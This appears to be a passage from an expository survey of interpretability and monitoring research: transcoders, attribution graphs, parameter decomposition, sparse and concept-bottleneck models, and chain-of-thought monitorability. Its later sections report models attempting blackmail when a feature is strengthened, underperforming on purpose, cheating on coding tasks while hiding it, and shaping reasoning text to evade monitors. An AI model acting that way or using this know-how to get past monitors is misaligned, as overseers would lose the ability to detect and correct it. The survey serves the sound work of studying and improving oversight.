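The strength $z_i$ depends on the text, but we can calculate the product $d_i\cdot e_j$ from the weights alone, like the channel scores for attention heads. If the product is 0.5 and feature $i$ has strength 3, feature $i$ adds 1.5 to the input of feature $j$, whatever the text.

Multiplying $e_i$ by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary shows which tokens activate an early feature most. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, these included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so Dunefsky and colleagues could guess, without looking at any text, that it detects surnames, mainly Polish ones. They also examined 50 transcoder features and 50 autoencoder features from Pythia 410M without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

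### From cross-layer transcoders to attribution graphs

Several MLPs in a row may strengthen the same concept. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven features, all of which stood for Copenhagen. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shorten such paths with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the stream at one layer but can write to the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and all later ones:

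$$a_\ell=\text{JumpReLU}(E_\ell h_\ell),\qquad \hat y_\ell=\sum_{k\le\ell}D_{k\to\ell}\,a_k$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The vector $\hat y_\ell$ estimates the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, and $D_{k\to\ell}$ contains the directions that features from layer $k$ write to layer $\ell$. Training compares the estimate with the real output at every layer and penalises active features. In the Copenhagen example, features in layer 1 replaced the whole chain.

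The substitute behind the Dallas trace was a cross-layer transcoder. On average, 235 of its 30 million features were active on each token, and its estimates had a normalised error of about 22%. Replacing the output of every MLP with such estimates gives a replacement model, which still uses the original attention heads. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because Ameisen and colleagues had picked prompts on which the original was right but not very confident.

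A substitute that is wrong half the time is a poor guide to the original, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt they study:

1. They run the original model and record what it does.
2. At every layer and token, they add an error term, the difference between the MLP's real output and the estimate.
3. They freeze the attention patterns and the divisors used in normalisation at the values from the original run.

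The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original because the error terms remove any difference, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way.

Freezing makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. An attribution graph has a node for every active feature, input token, error term and likely output. The edge from node $s$ to node $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all direct routes between them, including routes through attention heads. The weights of the edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and about 20% of the behaviour explained.

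### What the graphs show and leave out

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path computed the last digit, using features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Other paths estimated the sum, which together with the last digit determined the answer, 95.

The features for pairs of digits are necessary because a single feature can't detect a sum in one step. Suppose a feature adds a contribution $f(x)$ from the first number and $g(y)$ from the second, and is active when the total is positive. Then

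$$[f(1)+g(4)]+[f(2)+g(3)]=[f(1)+g(3)]+[f(2)+g(4)].$$

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

Reversing the features for a final 6 made Claude answer 98, which has the right tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Reversing the features for a final 9 fit this pattern less well, because Claude answered 91 rather than a number ending in 2, as 6 + 6 does.

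A graph built with frozen attention patterns can't show why a head attended where it did. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph links this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the induction step that located it. In another example, Claude is asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from a list, and it answers "B", for 1945. The graph traces that answer to a feature marking the correct option but doesn't show how Claude identified the option as correct.

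Error terms can also hide a calculation completely. In one test, a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters, and Claude refused. Almost every node at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. Attackers would use unusual text like this, and a transcoder trained on ordinary text is least accurate on it. The graphs also leave out features that something has suppressed. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer, which switch off when it recognises a famous name. To understand why Claude invents facts about someone, researchers may need to know why those features were inactive.

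The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues useful insight on only about a quarter of prompts and showed a planned rhyme in only about half of the poems they investigated. Neuronpedia reports that several groups have since built similar tools for open models and reproduced many of the original findings.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by removing features from the original model. The strength of one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the first feature. They also changed activations in both the corrected substitute and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about neighbouring steps than about long chains of steps.

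### Predicting which feature will steer the model

Two features can be most active on similar texts and promote similar words, yet affect the model's answer differently. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active when a model had to name the colour of grass. Both seemed to mean "green", but inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other did not change it.

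The two features connected to different later features. The one with no effect led to features for colour codes in programming, while the other led to features for naming colours. When the question was about the code for green, inhibiting the feature that had shown no effect did change the answer, to the code for blue.

With millions of features in one stream, many pairs have large weights between them although they are never active together. The researchers therefore multiply the direct weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a measure of how active $i$ is on real text when $j$ is active:

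$$\frac{\mathbb E[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which could change the answer to a given prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5:

| What Claude could see about each feature | Average score |
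|---|---|
| Texts on which it is most active | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Downstream connections helped, but not enough to rely on. Anthropic describes these results as preliminary.

The method has also identified a feature that matters for safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to blackmail the executive in Anthropic's test. Of several features related to desperation, only one led to downstream features about experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the rest led to features about discussing it. Strengthening that one made the model attempt blackmail, but strengthening any of the others did not. Someone choosing which feature to monitor by its label could easily have picked the wrong one.

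### Splitting the weights themselves

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, don't train a substitute. They rewrite each weight matrix of the original network as a sum:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top+\Delta$$

Each term $u_cv_c^\top$, called a subcomponent, is a rank-one matrix, so it reads along a single direction $v_c$ and writes along a single direction $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition.

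There are endless ways to split a matrix like this. To find a useful one, Bushnaq and colleagues look for subcomponents of which the model needs as few as possible at any one token. A separate network predicts the importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent there, from 0 (the model can do without it) to 1 (it can't). Training then tests the predictions by running the model with altered weights:

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top,\qquad m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le1$$

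If $g_c$ is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If $g_c$ is 0, $r_c$ can set it anywhere from fully off to fully on. The output should stay nearly the same for every choice of $r$. The remainder always counts as unnecessary, so removing some or all of it should also leave the output nearly the same.

Switching off all the unneeded subcomponents together is easier, but it can be misleading. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the score of a word and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the prediction, so the model does use them. A bad decomposition could also pass this test by having a separate subcomponent for every training text that reproduces the right output for that text alone. It fails if any combination of the other subcomponents may be on, because they interfere with the output.

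Trying every combination is infeasible, so Bushnaq and colleagues choose some values of $r$ at random and use gradient ascent to search for others that change the output as much as possible. Training against these worst cases is the main difference from their earlier method, which used only random removals.

The method found about 10,000 subcomponents in use across 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model needed an average of 205 of them per token. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. With all subcomponents on but without the remainder, the loss was 2.72. Weighting each subcomponent by its predicted importance raised the loss to 2.99, a level the original model had reached after about 9% of its training.

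The worst-case test also shows how incomplete the decomposition is. A 20-step search for harmful removals changed the output moderately (a divergence of 0.83), but a 160-step search raised the divergence to 25. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore ruins the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues want to improve on this but don't aim for perfect robustness, because a thorough enough search can always exploit the slight interference between thousands of unrelated subcomponents.

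The network that predicts importance is a large black box. Based on the reported settings, its transformer layers contain about 400 million parameters, six times as many as the model it helps explain. Researchers can check its predictions by removing subcomponents, but the computation required would matter for a monitor that had to run all the time.

### How the pieces compare with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same small model and replaced all four MLPs at once. For a given number of active pieces, the parameter decomposition damaged the model's predictions less, under three different ways of counting pieces. This comparison favours the decomposition, because it had trained on the final output while the transcoders had trained to match each layer. When the researchers gave all methods the same objective, the decomposition no longer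 had a clear advantage. The transcoders' performance then dropped more than the decomposition's when tested on an objective they hadn't trained on.

Subcomponents were about as readable as ordinary transcoder features, provided that the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. To measure readability, they showed a language model several texts on which a subcomponent or feature was active, plus one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out.

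The methods differed more clearly when the researchers allowed more pieces. Larger transcoders tend to split one general feature into many narrow ones, such as separate features for different contexts in which "during" comes next. In these experiments, the number of transcoder features in use grew almost as fast as the dictionary. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above), even when the researchers allowed eight times as many. This suggests that the number of subcomponents in use reflects something about the model and not just the settings.

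### Attention spread over several heads

Parameter decomposition also covers attention, which transcoders leave out. Each query subcomponent $c$ and key subcomponent $c'$ contribute separately to the attention score between positions $t$ and $s$. Leaving aside scaling and the rotation that encodes distance, the score in one head is

$$\sum_{c,c'}(v_c\cdot x_t)\,(u_c\cdot u_{c'})\,(v_{c'}\cdot x_s).$$

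The outer factors measure how strongly the text activates each subcomponent. The middle factor comes from the weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues include the rotation when they calculate it, so they can see how a pair's interaction changes with distance.

In the second layer of their model, one head looks like a typical previous-token head, putting about 60% of its attention on the token before. But the main pair of subcomponents behind this behaviour extends over several heads. Removing the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent had little effect. The heads seem to copy largely different information from those tokens, which may be why the model uses more than one.

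The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks, so it helps several heads find the last boundary in the text. Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and pairs with a key subcomponent for "it". Together they detect phrases like "it is", mostly in one head and partly in a second, but they sometimes link a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

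This matters for the separability premise because dividing a model into heads would split single operations across heads and mix parts of several operations within one head. Dividing it into layers at least keeps these attention operations whole.

### The princess and her crown

Given "The princess lost", the small model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction both when the rest are removed at random and when they are removed in the most damaging way. The set they found contained 150 subcomponents, and its two strongest routes to "her" were easy to interpret.

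One route starts at "princess", where the first layer's MLP detects words associated with women. Attention in the last layer then copies this information to the position of "lost" and raises the score of "her". The queries and keys involved are active on almost every token, so the model seems to get the information by routinely attending to the previous word. Removing the subcomponent that writes the result made the model predict "his". The other route starts at "lost", which the model identifies as a verb, and makes pronouns more likely.

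They then repeated the search while only ever switching off all the other subcomponents completely. This time six subcomponents were enough, and they belonged almost exactly to the same two routes. The next table gives the probability of "her" when the rest are off, partly on at random, or set to do as much damage as the search could find:

| Subcomponents kept | Rest off | Rest random | Rest at their worst |
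|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The small set explains only part of the model's prediction, although it is short, makes sense and also works for "The lady lost". It predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does, because it leaves out everything that favours other words. The remaining 144 subcomponents also contribute to the model's 0.586, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to understand most of them. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises the same concern about pruning in general, and cites earlier work in which similar techniques found well-performing subnetworks even in networks with random weights.

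For "The prince lost", 95 of the 150 subcomponents reappeared at the same positions, but the ones that carry femaleness forward did not. The six-piece version for "prince" predicted "his" even when the researchers ran it on "princess". The small model seems to predict "his" by default and to need a message only for "her". A monitor that looked for a message meaning "male" might therefore find nothing, even though the model had made a prediction about a man.

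To test whether they could control the model, the researchers changed the direction in which one subcomponent writes, so that the model completed text emoticons with a surprised face. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects. The researchers chose this task because a few subcomponents handled it almost exclusively, so the result is only a proof of concept.

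### Whether a readable substitute explains the original

Two systems can give the same answers by different methods. In Lange's example, one can multiply by repeated addition or by the method taught in school. Even a test on new numbers wouldn't show which method a system uses. The dispute over transcoders is about how much this difference in method matters.

A sparsity penalty can lead a transcoder to use a different method from the MLP it imitates. Suppose an MLP replaces each of three numbers with its absolute value, and the input $(1,-2,3)$ is very common in training. Suppose also that the penalty for each feature is its strength times the length of what it writes. A faithful transcoder would use three features, with strengths 1, 2 and 3, and a total penalty of 6. A single feature that activates on this input and writes $(1,2,3)$ would have a penalty of only $\sqrt{1+4+9}\approx3.7$.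 The penalty therefore favours a transcoder that has memorised the answer, even though the MLP calculates it.

Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a model's computation because their features can skip layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a toy network that performs logical operations in a known order. The transcoder replaced multi-step calculations with sums of one-step calculations, which gave the right outputs but hid the steps the network actually took. Common sparsity penalties encourage this, since every intermediate feature adds to the penalty. The version on the forum LessWrong adds preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk in their Copenhagen example,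 where the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph didn't. This is a serious fault for anyone looking for intermediate variables, because the transcoder can leave out the steps they want to find.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examines 13 open transcoders to see which of their parts correspond to anything in the original MLP. It finds many features that read and write in nearly the same directions as a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, such features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but accounted for 58% to 83% of all activity.

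The other features did poorly in two tests. When the researchers trained a transcoder twice from different random starting points, most of the features that appeared both times were copies of neurons. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, close to the 20,480 obtained by counting each original neuron's positive and negative responses separately. The researchers also compared how the transcoder and the MLP respond to tiny changes in the input. The match scored about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. The neuron copies alone scored as well as the full transcoder, while the other features alone scored about 0.05.

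Shabalin and Piotrowski then tried the neurons themselves as a substitute, keeping only the most active ones at each token. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons worse than transcoders on every measure, and Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. After they added a trained linear correction, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. As with the natural language autoencoders, reconstruction accuracy didn't show how well a method captured what the model uses.

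There are good arguments on the other side. Ameisen and colleagues use a graph only to form a hypothesis, which they then test on the original model, and the swap from Texas to California worked there. They also train the transcoder to match every layer's output, not just the final answer, which limits how far its method can diverge from the model's. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), where the researchers knew the network's true features, transcoders recovered them better than autoencoders did on every measure. But that network's MLPs were sparse by design, so they already resembled a transcoder, unlike ordinary MLPs.

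Transcoders also find concepts that no single neuron represents. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons that each had several meanings were active, but the transcoder combined neurons into features that stood for red alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model uses such features. They also tested only responses to tiny changes, so the other features may still matter under larger ones.

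Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a substitute with a different architecture and more capacity can always learn a structure of its own, so researchers have to guess in advance what form the model's computation takes. Their subcomponents are instead just another way of writing the original weights. But they too summarise the connections between subcomponents as attribution graphs, which can't be used to compute the model's output. They measure those connections with gradients, which can underestimate an effect when a head's attention is already almost entirely on one token. They also have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

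In one case, though, a graph of transcoder features would identify much the same parts of the model as a study of its original neurons. The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B also appear as features in three open transcoders. Removing those features' contributions cut the model's accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

For now, the choice depends partly on the size of the model. Researchers have used transcoders on commercial models, while the largest language model whose weights have been fully decomposed has four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues expect to find new problems in larger models and think they may need to rethink key parts of their method.

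## Models built so that their parts communicate legibly

Natural language autoencoders and transcoders leave the original model unchanged. Developers can also constrain a model during training to make it easier to interpret afterwards. Kaplan's 2022 idea of forcing some layers to communicate in language is a drastic example. Researchers have mostly tried milder constraints, though one of them is still extremely expensive.

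### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. After every training step, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models.

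The sparsity constraint gives single entries of the residual stream a meaning they lack in ordinary models, where one can rotate the whole stream, adjusting the weights to match, without changing the model's behaviour. In a sparse model, the same rotation would break the constraint by making more weights nonzero. For example, if a neuron reads only the first of two entries, with weights $(1,0)$, a 45-degree rotation turns the weights into $(0.71,\,0.71)$, doubling the number of nonzero weights. Training therefore favours messages that use few entries, and a monitor could in principle look up those entries by number.

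In one of 20 simple tests, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the earliest MLP detects an opening quote of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string. This circuit has nine connections, and the model still did the task almost perfectly when the researchers fixed everything else in it at its average value. Across all the tests, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same prediction loss.

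A second circuit has a fault that can be found by reading the value passed between its parts. The model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a single entry of the stream, which it uses to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

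More complicated tasks were harder to trace. The quote circuit's components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, while the bracket circuit's have 283, plus another 1,217 from parts the researchers left out of their description. Some concepts were also still spread over several neurons that had other functions.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run, partly because graphics cards handle dense matrices far more efficiently. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and consider it unlikely that such models will ever reach the frontier. A year later, Barez and colleagues describe both problems as unsolved. In its announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI is more hopeful that larger sparse models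 will follow, but says nothing guarantees it.

Sparse models could still help people read dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps that translate activations between them at every attention block and MLP. They changed the quote-type entry in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit for colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, and a sparse partner, like any other substitute, could use different methods from the dense model. The researchers suggest training such partners only on narrow subjects that matter for safety, such as deception, which would take less compute than covering everything.

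Weight-sparse models could also help researchers develop methods for interpreting individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

### Keeping connections short

An older approach tries to make the network form modules. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position in space and charges each connection for its length. In simplified form, training adds the penalty

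$$\lambda\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|,$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between two neurons and $d_{ij}$ the distance between them. A weight of 0.5 across a distance of 4 costs as much as a weight of 2 across a distance of 1. Gradient descent can shrink a long connection but can't move a neuron, so the method also swaps neurons during training when that shortens their connections. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) sums up the recipe as a sparsity penalty plus locality plus swapping.

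Short connections were meant to make modules visible to the naked eye in a drawing of the network. This addresses separability, but it doesn't make the messages between modules any easier to understand. The approach is also harder to apply to large transformers, because all components read from and write to one shared stream, so no component is far from another unless the designers also assign positions to the stream's entries.

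### Restricting messages to codes or concepts

Another approach is to limit what components can send, rather than which components can communicate. *Codebook Features* (2023) replaces the output of an attention head or MLP with the sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, the codebook. If a component had to choose 8 codes out of 1,024, it could send about $10^{19}$ different messages, or 65 bits, compared with the 12,288 bits of storage in one position of GPT-2 Small's residual stream.

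The codebooks act on each component's output before it enters the residual stream, so the stream still works as usual. If every head and MLP had a codebook, the stream would be the embedding plus a sum of known vectors, and a list of the active codes would fully record what the layers had written. Someone would still have to work out what each code means, as with sparse autoencoder features. But the model has to compute with the codes, whereas an autoencoder's features may play no part in the model's computation.

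The largest recent model of this general kind is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model described in Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It is a diffusion language model, meaning that it learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Its only bottleneck is a module between the last layer and the output, which rebuilds the activation from three parts: concepts with human-readable labels, concepts that training discovers without labels, and a remainder. The labels come from a library of over 33,000 concepts, which an automated annotator applied to more than a trillion tokens of text.

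Because the output step is linear, each concept's contribution to a token's score, or logit, can be calculated exactly. If a concept for weather has strength 2 and its direction has a value of 0.4 for the token "rain", it adds 0.8 to that token's logit. Someone who wants the answer to mention weather less can reduce the concept's strength.

Guide Labs claims that the module adds little overhead. It accounts for 4% of the model's parameters, and in the company's experiments it caused a small loss in efficiency that did not grow with scale. The company reports that Steerling's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. It also reports that larger models route more of each prediction through the concepts and less through the remainder.

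One objection, from a forum comment on *Steerling-8B*, is that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable without the labelled concepts causally affecting its decisions. The exact sum answers part of this, because a concept that adds 0.8 to a logit does affect the output. But the sum doesn't show that the label is right or that the concept played any role in earlier layers. A model could work out "Texas" in its middle layers and have only "Austin" and "cities" left at the bottleneck. All the layers before the bottleneck remain opaque to a monitor.

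### Written reasoning as the interface in wide use

The chain of thought that reasoning models write before they answer is already a common readable interface. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about 40 researchers from several leading AI companies and other organisations, calls this a new and fragile opportunity for safety.

They give two reasons why the text might expose misbehaviour. The first is necessity, meaning that a transformer can't carry out a long enough chain of steps without writing some of them down. The second is propensity, meaning that models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Necessity is the stronger basis for monitoring, because a model that needs to write out its steps can't stop doing so to conceal them. But necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears, which may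 not include the incriminating part, and it doesn't cover harmful acts that take little reasoning.

Cached keys and values also carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A conclusion that the model never outputs can therefore reach any later token, but it can only move up through the layers.

Whether the visible part stays readable depends on training. Developers typically reward reasoning models for good final answers, so the chain of thought can contain whatever helps produce them. Korbak and colleagues warn that much more training of this kind could make the text drift from ordinary language. Rewarding reasoning for being short or looking respectable could make it more misleading. Rewarding final answers for looking good could have the same effect, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answers. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well their models'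 reasoning can be monitored, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

### What tests have found since

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports 13 evaluations in which one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, must infer something about how the first did it. For example, a question includes a hint, and the monitor must judge whether the hint influenced the answer. The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor flags by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the positive cases and clears 90% of the negative ones scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores 0.

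Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability scores. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and the small model was easier to monitor. This approach takes extra compute, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

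A monitor can succeed without a full account of the model's reasoning. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication. A monitor that can supply that fact can still follow the reasoning. They also found that an apparent drop in one of their earlier results was noise, because the model had mostly stopped underperforming on purpose and there was almost nothing for the monitor to detect.

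Some of the tests also have faulty labels. One group of coding tasks sets a length limit far below the length of a reference solution, which is supposed to make it impossible to pass without cheating. When outside researchers recreated these tasks, a model met one 96-character limit honestly with a 93-character program. A monitor that correctly found no cheating in that case would lose points.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. The main cause was that Astra writes less reasoning, and sometimes none. In a few tests, the monitors did worse on Astra even when its reasoning was long. On some health questions, for example, information about a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave other reasons for them.

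Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggle to do this, even when told that someone is monitoring them. Later tests asked models to write their reasoning in a particular form, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When told not to think about a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. A monitor would have had to examine the activations to find the reasoning behind that answer.

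When Astra was told to do badly on a test without being caught, it evaded even monitors designed to detect this. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that inference, because a chain of thought could help with a harmful task while containing only the task's harmless parts. Similarly, someone planning a revolution can use a notebook that the police read, by writing down train times but never the plan.

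Monitors that also see a model's actions still catch much of this, and monitors that see only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. But OpenAI says that further declines of this size would soon make it much less confident in its current monitoring. It lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

### Training the text to be informative

If training can make written reasoning less useful to a monitor, it might also make it more useful. Rewarding a model whenever a monitor is satisfied is risky, because the model may learn to satisfy the monitor instead. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use a reward that involves no monitor. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ chains of thought $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each followed by an output $o_i$. The reward is

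$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\log\frac{p(o_i\mid x,z_i)}{\frac1n\sum_k p(o_i\mid x,z_k)},$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. It measures how much more likely the output is after its own chain of thought than after an average one. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.3, so the logarithm is $\ln 3\approx1.1$. If all four chains made the output equally likely, it would be 0.

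The model could also earn this reward by using a private code, such as writing "copper" whenever it was about to cheat. The researchers therefore penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, as it would if it gave an ordinary word a new, secret meaning.

They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to cheat on programming tasks and hide this from a monitor:

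| Version of the model | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to hide its cheating | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| New reward, no penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| New reward with penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Rewarding longer reasoning alone raised the first figure only to 3.9%. In a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, training for brevity had modestly lowered monitorability on one set of science questions, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale. The method recovered about 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

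Even with the penalty, the monitor missed most of the cheating. The reward also depends only on what the text reveals about the output, so the model gets no reward for stating a motive that doesn't change the output. Anwar and colleagues don't yet know how well the gains persist through further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

### Reasoning in vectors

In latent reasoning, a model feeds its activations back in as its next input instead of writing out intermediate steps as text. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a model might never have to express its reasoning in words.

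A written token must come from a fixed vocabulary, and training on human text gives the entries in that vocabulary their usual meanings. Vectors don't have these restrictions, and training can adjust them directly through their derivatives, shaping them into whatever format works best for the model. An operator could still keep an equally complete record by saving every vector, but it would be less legible, and reading it would depend entirely on tools such as the Jacobian lens, which has worked on some models that loop through their layers. Korbak and colleagues suggest studying hybrids that reason partly in vectors and partly in text.

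Astra reportedly repeats some of its layers, a design known as recurrent depth. This is a more limited change, because each step must still end in a token from the vocabulary. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes the amount of repetition as small, but lists it as one possible reason that monitorability fell further than earlier trends would suggest. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its text, and links that control to the model's improved ability to work without written reasoning. Repeating layers could still contribute indirectly by improving that ability.

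The argument has divided people who agreed on the principle. Ryan Greenblatt called Astra's apparent ability to do hard mathematics "in its head" extremely concerning, while OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki warned that confused reporting could start a race toward models that can't be monitored. Both had signed the 2025 position paper, as TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes.

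### Changes to the stream itself

Developers are also changing the stream for reasons unrelated to monitoring. Models like DeepSeek-V4 use parallel streams, which widen the record, and mix them, so a feature found in one stream may have moved partly into another a few layers later. A monitor can account for this if it also records the mixing matrices, but a probe trained on only one stream could lose track of the feature.

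Attention residuals, which give each later layer a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, also require a larger record, but the mixture weights show how much of each output a later layer receives. In a plain residual stream, researchers have to estimate this from the weight matrices or by intervening on the model. A monitor could see from the mixture weights that layer 30 had drawn heavily on layer 3, but someone would still have to work out what layer 3 had written.
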